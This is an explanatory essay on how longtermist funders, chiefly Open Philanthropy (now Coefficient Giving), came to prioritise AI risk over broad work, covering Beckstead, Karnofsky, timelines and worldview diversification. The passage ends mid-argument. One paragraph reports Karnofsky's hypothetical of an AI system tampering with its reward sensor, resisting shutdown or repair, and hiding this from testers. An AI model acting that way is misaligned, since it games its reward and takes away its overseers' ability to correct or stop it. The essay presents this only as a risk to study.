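# How longtermist funders divide their money between broad work and AI-focused work

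## What choice do longtermist funders face?

Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the far future are a main consideration, or the main one, in deciding what to do. Longtermist funders can support broad or targeted work. Broad work is meant to improve the future in many ways, such as through better institutions, forecasting or science, or a larger pool of capable people. Targeted work is meant to improve it in one specific way, such as by lowering the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). The largest longtermist funder, Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since November 2025), began by considering causes of every kind and came to spend most of its catastrophic-risk funding on AI.

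The philosopher Nick Beckstead made the longtermist case at book length in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years. If so, the expected value of the future (the value of each way it might go, weighted by its probability) is astronomically great. Some things people could do now would shift the course of that future by more than a ridiculously small amount, and Beckstead counts an expected improvement of one part in a million as enough. The effect of present actions on that course therefore matters most, in expectation and for the world as a whole. Beckstead considers only good and bad consequences, leaving aside justice, special obligations and how much the living should have to give up. He says he does not have great confidence in the conclusion.

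A grant today could affect people in the far future through its indirect effects. Suppose a doctor cures a child's blindness. Beckstead calls the child's better life the proximate benefit. But the parents also gain free time, the school spends less on the child, and the child grows up to do more productive work. These effects help other people, who affect others in turn. Many of these ripple effects only speed up development, so the world arrives sooner at a place it was heading for anyway. Other actions change where the world is heading. One of Beckstead's examples is the US Constitution, because the men who wrote it could easily have written something else, and it is now hard to amend. Preventing human extinction would be the extreme case of such a change.

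Funders usually talk about global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of harm that could threaten civilisation worldwide. The term covers both extinction and disasters that humanity would survive. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. Such a disaster would kill or ruin vast numbers of people now alive, so a donor can want to prevent it without being a longtermist.

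### Broad and targeted work

The distinction between broad and targeted work comes from the same thesis. Beckstead wrote that broad approaches "focus on unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects", while targeted ones aim at more specific effects on the far future. He meant the two words to mark the ends of a spectrum. Better education for talented young people is very broad, stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth is very targeted, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future is somewhere in between.

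He did not claim to know whether broad or targeted work was better, and wrote that nobody knew how far the ripple effects of ordinary good works extend or how positive they are. If the best opportunities are broad, a longtermist may end up funding much the same things as any other thoughtful donor, but if they are targeted, ordinary standards of doing good could be badly wrong. He had already moved reducing suffering on factory farms well down his own list of priorities because he thought it had few ripple effects on the far future. In a talk that July, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, he described the choice as one between addressing specific pivotal challenges and improving humanity's general capacity to deal with whatever challenges come.

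A common argument for broad work appeals to history. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, quotes Beckstead's version. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources it has. In Beckstead's version, someone in 1500 reads about a telephone in a novel and decides to help future people communicate over long distances. Drafting telephone designs would be pointless, since he knows almost nothing about how a telephone might work. He would do better to become a teacher, or to resist political and religious threats to science.

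The philosopher Toby Ord has two replies, which the EA Forum entry also reports. The first is that most of today's existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of permanent ruin for humanity's prospects) comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century, so targeted work now has something definite to aim at. The second is that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more money than targeted work, so even people who disagree somewhat about the merits of the two should favour targeted work. But the second reply relies on an average over an enormous category, so a funder can learn little from it about a particular broad project, which may be as short of money as any targeted one.

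### Three tests for a cause

Ord's point about money is an example of a test that Open Philanthropy applied to causes (problems or fields such as malaria or housing policy) before it looked for anyone to fund. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* lists three such tests and treats them as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little money and effort the problem receives relative to its size. Tractability is how much progress philanthropic money can bring about.

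Neglectedness is the least obvious of these, but comparing cancer with tuberculosis illustrates it. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths but attracts about 100 times as much research funding (over $80 billion a year against $800 million), or about twelve times as much per death. Other things equal, the next dollar should do more good in tuberculosis research.

Lead poisoning passes all three tests. Coefficient Giving attributes more than 1.5 million deaths a year to it, although the announcement of the organization's new name gave a figure of around 1 million (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Before 2024, philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on the problem. There are also remedies that work. After researchers found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh in 2019, the authorities acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

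Over about a decade, the funder came to put significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, because it found that a problem that looks hopeless in the second year may become tractable by the fifth. This change favours very large problems with uncertain solutions, and global catastrophic risks are among the clearest examples.

The tests are hard to apply to broad work. A funder can't use a death toll to measure the importance of "better institutions", and to judge how neglected the cause is, they would first have to decide whether every government department's budget counts towards it. A future AI catastrophe has no known death toll either, but a funder can at least count the people and money already working to prevent one, and then ask what more of each would achieve.

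### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, were starting a foundation, Good Ventures, and wanted advice on how to use it. They met GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most effective ones. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the meeting led to GiveWell Labs, a joint project that could investigate any cause anywhere in the world. The project began exploring global catastrophic risks in 2013 and became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. It separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and shortened its name to Open Philanthropy two years later.

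Good Ventures supplied most of the money, and Open Philanthropy's staff chose causes and investigated grants. For most of those years the staff worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", in the words of *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025). That arrangement loosened as other donors joined, which was a large part of why Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its programmes became funds that outside donors can pay into. Good Ventures is still the main source of money. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026).

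Open Philanthropy's *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios* describes different standards for the two portfolios. For global health and wellbeing, staff ask how much a grant increases wellbeing or health (in units such as years of life). They rely on evidence and track record, and expect recognisable results within about ten years. For global catastrophic risks, they ask how much a grant reduces the chance of an event that would endanger billions of people. Evidence there is often thin, and some of the main premises may stay unclear for decades. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, a funder learns very little about whether its grants helped.

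The choice between broad and targeted work therefore arises mainly inside the catastrophic-risks portfolio. Open Philanthropy was only ever partly a longtermist funder, and its health side is very large, with $4.5 billion committed to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Health grants may well have good ripple effects, but they do not count as broad work in the sense above, because the funder chooses them for their effects on health and wellbeing rather than on the far future.

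Smaller funders with longtermist aims include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from individuals. Tallinn gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### Sorting four grants

Even with these definitions, it is hard to decide which grants are broad. The EA Forum entry uses malaria bed nets as an example of narrow (that is, targeted) work, since a net saves a life in one way and in a few steps. But Wiblin (2015), in *What is a “broad intervention” and what is a “narrow intervention”?*, lists the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for such nets, among typical broader options, assuming the donor's goal is general human empowerment.

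Wiblin's explanation is that people use one pair of words for several distinctions. A plan may have few or many steps between the grant and the result, and it may have few or many separate paths to that result. In a comment on the post, Owen Cotton-Barratt kept "broad" and "narrow" for the number of paths and used "direct" and "indirect" for the number of steps. He was most suspicious of plans with a single long path, because one mistake anywhere along it could make the whole plan fail. Plans with many paths can fail too. Wiblin points out that a project might improve forecasting in a dozen ways and still be worthless if better forecasting turns out to do harm. Most real plans are mixtures. For example, a campaign to change education policy depends on one change in the law, which may then do good in many ways.

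Consider four invented grants of $1 million each:

- An alignment laboratory, where researchers look for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.
- A respirator stockpile for hospital and food workers, for use if someone releases an engineered virus.
- A forecasting platform, on which people put probabilities on questions about wars, epidemics, elections and new technologies.
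- A fellowship that supports twenty people for a year while they prepare to work on whichever global catastrophe worries them most.

A funder can sort these grants by stated purpose, which is the aim given in the grant agreement. It can sort them by route to impact, which means counting the separate paths from the grant to a better future. Or it can wait a few years and see what the recipients do. For example, sixteen of twenty fellows might take jobs in AI safety, three might go into biosecurity and one might take an unrelated job.

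| Invented grant | Stated purpose | Route to impact | What recipients end up doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment laboratory | Targeted | Targeted | Targeted |
| Respirator stockpile | Targeted | Targeted | Targeted |
| Forecasting platform | Broad | Broad | Broad |
| Fellowship | Broad | Broad, if the fellows can really choose among risks | Mostly targeted, at AI |

The laboratory is easy to classify. The respirators would also help in an ordinary influenza pandemic, but they would still help in only one way, by keeping a pathogen out of people's lungs. The platform stays broad as long as its questions are varied.

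How the fellowship is classified depends on the criterion. It is broad by stated purpose but four-fifths AI work by the fellows' later jobs, so the funder could truthfully report either $1 million of broad spending or $800,000 of AI spending. Classifying it by its route to impact requires details that the advertisement may leave out. If the fellows have advisers on nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, several paths are open and the grant is broad. The grant is targeted if the selectors admit only machine learning graduates and place them all in AI laboratories, even though its stated purpose is the same.

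From here on, "broad" and "targeted" describe a grant's route to impact, judged by the paths open when the grant was made. This test is the closest to Beckstead's definition. It also avoids relying on a stated purpose, which is easy to write, or on the fellows' careers, which become visible too late to have guided the funder's decision. The test requires judgement. If a funder can foresee that four in five fellows will choose AI, the other paths should count for less because few fellows will take them.

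Funders' budgets don't divide exactly into broad and AI-focused work. Open Philanthropy placed forecasting and capacity building (grants that increase the number, skill or coordination of people working on a set of problems) under global catastrophic risks, alongside AI and biosecurity. It placed scientific research and innovation policy, which can improve the future in many ways, under global health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving now has a fund for work that cuts across catastrophic risks, including fellowships and career support. But in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), it gave one combined figure for its AI grants to technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding", which covers much of what a fellowship does. The invented fellowship could be counted under the cross-cutting fund or under AI, depending on which team approved it.

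## Why did Open Philanthropy make AI a priority?

Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016, after Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, changed his mind. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell in 2007, later ran Open Philanthropy, and left in April 2024. In 2012 he publicly criticised the best-known charity working on AI risk, but by 2016 he was planning to put more senior staff time into AI than into any other cause. His writing from each stage shows how much of the reasoning depended on guesses about when powerful AI would arrive.

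### Doubts about the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a small charity that worried about the arrival of an AI vastly more intelligent than people. It hoped to work out in advance how to give such an AI goals that humans could live with. Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the discussion off. But he didn't think the Institute was a good place to send money.

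People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, and in 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend it. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched on the Institute's AI, even after a hundred of the world's most able people had checked a formal proof that its goals were safe. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can experiment first, and the Institute itself said a small error would be enough for catastrophe.

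He also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it works out the best route and displays it, then leaves the driver to decide what to do. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky argued that nearly all existing software worked as a tool and that very capable AI probably could too, so a charity that encouraged people to build agents might be making things worse. Finally, he objected that the Institute's scenario depended on many specific events, including a sudden jump to general intelligence. He thought it more than 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

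He was also unimpressed by the organisation, which had few endorsements from people with relevant expertise and few ways of testing its own performance. In 2009, when its budget was $541,080, it lost $118,803 to theft. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not clearly answered. Muehlhauser later worked on AI at Open Philanthropy.

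Some of the Institute's supporters argued that the stakes were high enough for even a tiny chance of success to justify a donation. Karnofsky rejected this argument, as did the Institute's leading figures. He called it "Pascal's Mugging", a name for arguments in which an enormous imagined payoff makes up for any improbability. He would need a more than tiny chance of success before supporting AI work himself. He still called reducing existential risk a promising cause, and advised donors set on it to put their money in a fund and wait for better organisations.

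### General progress or particular risks

Karnofsky then leaned more toward something close to broad work. In GiveWell's *Flow-through effects*, a May 2013 post, he argued that economic development and "general human empowerment" improve the world in ways nobody plans. Nearly every measure of the quality of life had risen since the Industrial Revolution, and many of the side effects people had feared, such as acid rain, had receded. People who escape malaria can help others, so the indirect benefits of a bed net might be larger than the direct ones.

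In the comments he gave a numerical example. A donor can try to solve problem X, with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, or problem Y, with a 0.1% chance of saving a million. Counting only direct effects, Y is ten times better (1,000 expected lives against 100). But suppose that 1% of the people saved go on to tackle the remaining problem, with the same odds as the donor. Solving X then creates ten new problem-solvers and a roughly 1% chance that one of them solves Y. Karnofsky concluded that X was now about ten times better than Y. In fact his numbers give a near tie, because the donor has only a 10% chance of solving X in the first place:

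- Working on X: 10% × (1,000 + 1% × 1,000,000) = 1,100 expected lives.
- Working on Y: 0.1% × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected lives, plus about one more from indirect effects.

In a comment on the post, Beckstead objected that the example worked only because Y was so large and could be solved all at once. In ordinary cases, he argued, a grant with ten times the direct benefits should have about ten times the indirect benefits, so indirect effects would not change the ranking. Karnofsky accepted this. Ord added that showing that the indirect effects of growth are good is far from showing that they are large.

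Karnofsky also considered whether progress might be dangerous. In Open Philanthropy's *Possible global catastrophic risks*, he called global catastrophic risks the "most worrying counterpoint" to his view, because greater power over the environment might also mean greater disasters. That July, Karnofsky (2013) argued in *Empowerment and Catastrophic Risk* that faster progress was probably safer than slower progress. Progress helps protect against asteroids and natural pandemics without making either more likely. When it does create a danger, such as an engineered virus, it also brings the defence sooner. He expected many of the worst risks to be ones nobody had yet imagined, and thought a richer and more capable world would handle those better.

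He allowed for an exception when people had identified a risk before the technology behind it existed and had a promising plan to avert it. Slower development might then be safer while they carried out the plan. He knew of no compelling example. By 2016 he thought AI met the first condition, but he still had no plan and did not conclude that AI research should slow down.

### The search for a risk to fund

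Open Philanthropy started comparing catastrophic risks in earnest in 2014. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Alexander Berger, now chief executive of Coefficient Giving, first set aside most natural disasters. He reasoned that if humanity faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, it would have had only about a 4% chance of surviving for 300,000 years (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times), so the background risk is probably much lower. New technologies have no comparable record to suggest that their risk is low.

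He then looked at where other philanthropists were giving. By his estimate, American donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. He knew of no other catastrophic risk that attracted more than single-digit millions. This left three contenders. He ranked biosecurity first, research on geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) second, and AI third.

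Berger was inclined to defer to AI researchers, most of whom did not seem worried about powerful autonomous systems. He guessed that AI would get less money than the other two. Karnofsky added a note disagreeing, because he thought the stakes justified some work even if it would probably achieve nothing. He also wanted to know why so few people were doing any. Researchers might have had good reasons to think that preparation could wait, but he guessed that hardly anyone had looked into it.

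In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Many leading AI researchers then signed an open letter, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for research. Open Philanthropy described the conference as "a major update", but in early 2015 it still ranked biosecurity first. AI was in a second group with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and work that cut across several risks, such as forecasting or making society more resilient to shocks. So about a year before the 2016 decision, AI and some fairly broad work had the same rank. Staff were unsure whether Musk's gift had left any gaps for them to fill.

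Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short review that staff wrote after the conference, found reason for concern in the open letter whether or not the signatories meant what they signed. If they really supported research on losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they didn't, they had probably not thought about it much, which was also concerning. The letter could therefore hardly have counted against the cause. It was decent evidence that mainstream researchers would tolerate the subject, but it could not show how many of them were worried.

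### What changed Karnofsky's mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) said that he had gone from sceptic to advocate on AI, and that this was a major reason Open Philanthropy took it on. A longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the history.

In 2012 he assumed that any important subject has experts. The experts on AI weren't endorsing the Singularity Institute, so he thought they probably had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to state. His best guess was that these had something to do with tools and agents. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and got to know people who worked in machine learning. He learned that their colleagues mostly had no such counterarguments and were either uninterested in the topic or afraid of looking unserious.

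The reception of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, surprised Karnofsky more. The book made much the same case as the Institute, and he had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. But Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of them used his distinction between tools and agents. He was also losing confidence in that distinction, because reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards, looked like a quicker way to build a good agent than a good tool, and deep learning produced systems whose workings people could not easily inspect.

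He concluded that there was no field of experts on the long-term risks of AI. This explained why the supposed experts had been silent, but it did not make the risk more likely. He also had few people to learn from, and most of those who had thought hard about the subject belonged to the effective altruism community. He came to trust that community's arguments more, partly because it seemed to have been right about AI early.

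Karnofsky's standards of evidence had also changed. He used to think that people improve the world mainly by trying things, seeing what happens and adjusting. But when he read the history of science and philanthropy, he found more successes than he expected among people who had simply reasoned their way to a conclusion, such as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued for equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery. Work on a technology that did not yet exist could offer little feedback, so this change made such work easier to fund. Karnofsky also mentioned that he now shared a house with Beckstead, though he thought his social circle had played a minor part in changing his views. He acknowledged that his new views might be as flawed as his old ones.

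### The case of May 2016

Karnofsky set out the case for prioritizing AI in two essays that Open Philanthropy published in 2016. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced the term transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky gave examples that would probably qualify. One was AI that could do most of the world's full-time jobs, or jobs earning more than half of all wages, for about what human workers cost. Another was AI that could do all the work of the scientists behind an equally transformative technology. Transformative AI need not resemble a human mind or be good at everything.

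He then gave a timeline, an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. He put the chance that it would arrive within 20 years at 10% or more. He considered this figure moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

Surveys gave him some support. In one, leading researchers named the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. But Karnofsky gave surveys little weight, because he thought that most people answered them off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were close friends of his and fairly early in their careers. (Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.)

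The advisers and three other young researchers listed the "core open problems" of AI, the kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. The list did not look especially long, several problems might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. A very long and varied list, with each problem needing its own breakthrough, would have made transformative AI look far away. The group's combined views suggested a 10% or greater chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

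The list was unpublished, and Karnofsky said he did not expect the essay to convince outsiders. He did say what would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer list or more pessimistic advisers. Among other comparisons, he put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less. He was therefore doing more than refusing to rule something out, and in his view this separated his estimate from Pascal's Mugging. Even so, the estimate helped set the priorities of a very large foundation, and it came mainly from six young researchers and their own list.

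Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the second essay, subtitled "The Philanthropic Opportunity", applied the three tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability.

On importance, he expected AI to do more good than harm overall but thought it could cause a global catastrophe through misuse, for instance by a dictator or a terrorist group, or through an accident. As an example of an accident, he described a system that learns to maximise a reward signal. In a video game, the system can only get more reward by playing better. A more capable system with access to the outside world might instead tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then try to stop anyone from shutting it down or repairing it. Testers could miss the problem because the system might not attempt this until it was capable and free enough to succeed.

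Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely. But he argued that the stakes were far higher than in American policy, another area Open Philanthropy funded, and that this more than made up for the work having only a 10% chance of being relevant within 20 years. This made AI "something of an outlier" in importance. He did not calculate how much higher the stakes were. To compensate, they would have to be more than ten times as high at 10%, and more than a hundred times as high at 1%, the figure he was highly confident in. The stakes easily exceed both thresholds for a longtermist who counts all future generations, but a donor who counts only people now alive would have to examine the numbers more closely.

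It was simpler to argue that the field was neglected. According to Coefficient Giving's earlier review, the two best-known organisations in the field, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit AI laboratory, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. Academic machine learning gave researchers little incentive to study the risks.

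Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He used to think AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that any technical work done so far in advance would be irrelevant. He had changed his mind for two reasons. First, if transformative AI came within 20 years, it might well use methods related to those of 2016. Second, researchers had shown him problems that seemed worth studying regardless of when it came, such as how to make a system behave well in situations unlike those it was trained on.

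The 20-year forecast therefore made the risk more important, present-day research more likely to be relevant, and the cause urgent. Karnofsky believed that philanthropy in a new field often takes decades to produce results, so even a risk 20 years away called for an early start. If the forecast was wrong, all three points were weaker.

### Staff time and reservations

Open Philanthropy's first large commitment to AI was senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. Few organisations were ready to receive a grant, and finding or creating others would be slow. Karnofsky normally preferred causes with plenty of ready grantees, so he had hesitated. He described the decision as hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. He promised a formal review in about a year.

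Staff also looked for critics. They asked for 35 conversations with AI and machine learning researchers they did not already know well, and had held 25 by the time of the essay. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most researchers seemed broadly sympathetic. The conversations made Open Philanthropy slightly more confident.

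A slight increase seems about right. Most of the researchers had spent little time on the question, so their sympathy was not an expert endorsement. A few prominent people whom Karnofsky suspected of being highly sceptical had declined to talk. The conversations also showed that Open Philanthropy could work in the field without antagonising the researchers in it, which mattered a good deal because it hoped to recruit from among them.

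Karnofsky ended with reservations. He acknowledged that his timeline was highly debatable. AI laboratories might do all the necessary safety work themselves, which would make the grants unnecessary. Catastrophic accidents might be fairly easy to prevent, or planning for such a distant technology might be futile. Publicity could also do harm by encouraging exaggerated news stories and then premature regulation. In 2016 he thought government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful.

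Karnofsky also worried that he and his colleagues might be in an "echo chamber", with their closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing what they already believed. He had good reason to worry. The three main advisers were friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. Daniel Dewey, who had surveyed the field for Open Philanthropy, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute and had been a research associate at MIRI. These connections were also an advantage, as Karnofsky said, because they gave him access to the people who had thought most about the problem. The 25 conversations helped to test whether outsiders found his views unreasonable, but they could do little to test the timeline, which depended on months of detailed discussion that the outsiders had not taken part in.

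### Enlarging the field

Since nobody could say when transformative AI would come or what it would look like, Karnofsky preferred work that seemed "robustly likely to be useful" to work that relied on a precise prediction. Above all, he wanted more people thinking about the risks, especially people with strong technical backgrounds. His plans included research grants, policy analysis and what he called "pipeline building", such as fellowships for people who would understand both machine learning and its dangers.

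A technical result may become useless when the technology changes, but the researcher who produced it can move on to the new problem. Karnofsky made this point, arguing that a larger field might prove useful even if none of the early research did.

The first AI funding was therefore partly general, since it was meant to help whether the danger came from accident or misuse, and whether it came in 15 years or 50. It was still targeted work when judged by the number of ways a grant could help, because all of them involved AI. For example, a researcher who has spent five years on reward signals won't be much use in a pandemic. The forecasting and resilience projects that had ranked equally with AI in early 2015 were more general, because they could help against several different catastrophes.

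### Later forecasts

In 2018 Open Philanthropy began to divide its money into buckets, each reserved for one worldview, so it could fund AI work without everyone in the organisation being persuaded of the case for it. Its staff kept trying to improve the forecast, most ambitiously in Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). Cotra used the human brain and biological evolution as guides to how much computation training a transformative AI system might take, then estimated when someone could afford it. Her central estimate was around 2050.

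In 2021, Tom Davidson took almost the opposite approach, setting aside nearly everything known about AI itself and asking how often other ambitious research goals succeed after a given number of years of trying. He arrived at about an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036, the end of Karnofsky's 20 years. The same year, Joe Carlsmith estimated a roughly 5% chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

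Karnofsky drew on this research in 2021 for a series of essays on what he called the "most important century". He now estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He argued that if it came, people alive today might be living through the period that settles humanity's long-run future. The reports improved on the private list of 2016 because a critic could change one of their assumptions and see how the estimated date changed. They did less to address the worry about an echo chamber, because they still relied on many judgements by people who worked for the funder.

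### The reasons for urgency in 2026

Berger, who in 2014 had been inclined to rank AI below the other contenders, changed his mind slowly. In his letter of March 2026, he wrote that he had at first doubted that his colleagues' work on AI was as important or tractable as they thought. At the start of each recent year he had half expected progress to slow down, but it had not. He wrote that people with "short timelines", who expected transformative AI within a few years, had predicted events much better than he had. He pointed to AI systems doing substantial parts of engineering projects, and to measurements by the research organisation METR suggesting that the length of software task AI could complete was growing faster than before. In a footnote he admitted that extending a trend this way is also how people get caught up in financial bubbles.

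A few months later Emily Oehlsen, the president of Coefficient Giving and head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking, gave similar reasons for hurrying. According to Coefficient Giving's post on the expansion, her AI timelines had shortened because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write code, the revenue of leading AI companies and her own daily use of AI. She was uncertain about the projections but thought people who took short timelines seriously were looking "increasingly correct".

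These are good reasons to move towards short timelines. Someone who has repeatedly predicted a slowdown that did not come should trust their method less, as Berger did. But this track record is much better evidence about how quickly AI becomes more capable than about how likely a capable system is to cause a catastrophe, or whether a grant can make one less likely. The case for spending also depends on those last two questions.

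Berger and Oehlsen also had reasons that did not depend on the date. Berger wrote that by early 2025, AI systems had become good enough for researchers to run useful safety experiments on them. Technical safety research had previously lacked promising directions, but now it mainly lacked money and people. This change removed much of Karnofsky's old doubt about working on a technology that did not exist. Oehlsen expected a wave of new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so a grant now would prepare them to use that money well.

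Berger described Coefficient Giving's approach as diversified, with support for work that looks good across many possible futures, which is close to what Karnofsky wanted in 2016. Most of its AI teams specialise by subject and plan for transformative AI arriving at a range of dates. One newer team, under Claire Zabel, is working out what to do if it arrives within the next few years. Three of the organisation's forecasters, Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith, left in 2025. Berger welcomed the growth of other places to do their kind of research, but said that he needed more people who could turn it into plans for grants.

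### Which steps need short timelines?

Suppose that transformative AI is in fact fifty years away. Some parts of the case would survive this better than others.

| Step in the case | What it rests on | If transformative AI is fifty years away |
|---|---|---|
| The stakes are exceptionally high | A judgement about what AI could do | Still holds for a longtermist |
| Few others are funding the work | A count of funders in 2016 | True at the time, but others have decades to join in |
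| Present technical research will be relevant | Future AI resembling present systems | Weaker |
| The field needs more people | People being able to adapt | Holds, with longer to pay off |
| AI deserves more attention than other causes | Largely the 20-year forecast | Much weaker |
| Grants should be faster and larger | Short timelines and expected new donors | Weaker, unless the donors arrive |

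Karnofsky said in 2016 that if there were no serious chance of transformative AI within 20 years, AI would probably still be one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but a lower priority. Similarly, Oehlsen thought in 2026 that most of Coefficient Giving's AI work was worth doing even under long timelines.

That may well be right, but a grant can be worth making and still not be the best use of the money. If there are fifty years to prepare, the case for broad work is stronger, because general gains in science, forecasting or government have time to build up and the details of the eventual danger are harder to foresee. Beckstead's novel-reader of 1500, for example, did better to become a teacher than to draw telephones. If there are only five years, work aimed directly at the danger is probably the better choice.

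Very short timelines also weaken the case for some AI grants. A fellowship for undergraduates, who may need several more years of training before they can do useful research, made sense in 2016 with a 20-year horizon. It makes less sense if transformative AI is three years away, because the same money might do more good buying computing power for researchers who are already trained. Enlarging the field helps with many kinds of AI danger, but only if the new people have time to learn the work before the danger arrives.

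## How does a funder decide how much each cause gets?

Open Philanthropy first split its capital among worldviews, and the causes that suited each worldview then competed for that worldview's share. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These beliefs may concern facts, morality, or how to reason when both are uncertain. Worldview diversification means putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. Karnofsky recommended it for large funders, but not for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

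### Why a single measure favours one worldview

A funder could estimate how much good every grant does per dollar, in the same unit, and fund the best. Karnofsky compared malaria nets with campaigns against caging hens. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that the campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gets two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years (200 × 2 × 0.25), so each hen-year costs one cent.

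If a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a human's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If the human year matters 100 times as much, they do 100 times as much good. If hens don't matter at all, the campaigns do no good. The two causes do equal good per dollar only if a human year matters about 10,000 times as much as a hen's, and Karnofsky thought it unlikely that the true ratio was so close to that figure. Under almost any other ratio, all the money would go to one cause.

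Longtermism widens the gap. In the 2021 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra said a longtermist might think the future is 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present. At that scale, a funder that thought longtermism had only a 1% chance of being right could still end up giving all its money to longtermist causes.

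Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy to accept the risk that all its grants would fail, provided the expected benefits were large enough, so he did not appeal to caution when deciding how much each cause should get. Investors diversify because losing everything would ruin them, but a foundation whose grants all fail has only done no good.

### Four objections to the single measure

By January 2018 Open Philanthropy had four objections to ranking all causes on one scale. The most technical is that nobody knows which unit to use, and the choice can reverse the ranking even when a donor's beliefs stay the same. A donor might think it equally likely that a chicken matters 1% as much as a human and that it doesn't matter at all. If she counts in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, which is enough to rank animal causes well above human ones. If she counts in chicken lives,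 a human is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other. The average is then astronomical too, so human causes rank higher.

Some people favour conventional causes because they distrust speculative estimates. A funder who assigns a probability to that distrust being justified, and then multiplies it by a speculative estimate of the far future's value, has already rejected their view by relying on the kind of estimate they distrust.

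The third objection is practical. A foundation that spent all its money on preventing catastrophes would have no track record to show other donors. Funding several causes also gives staff the experience to expand whichever one later looks best.

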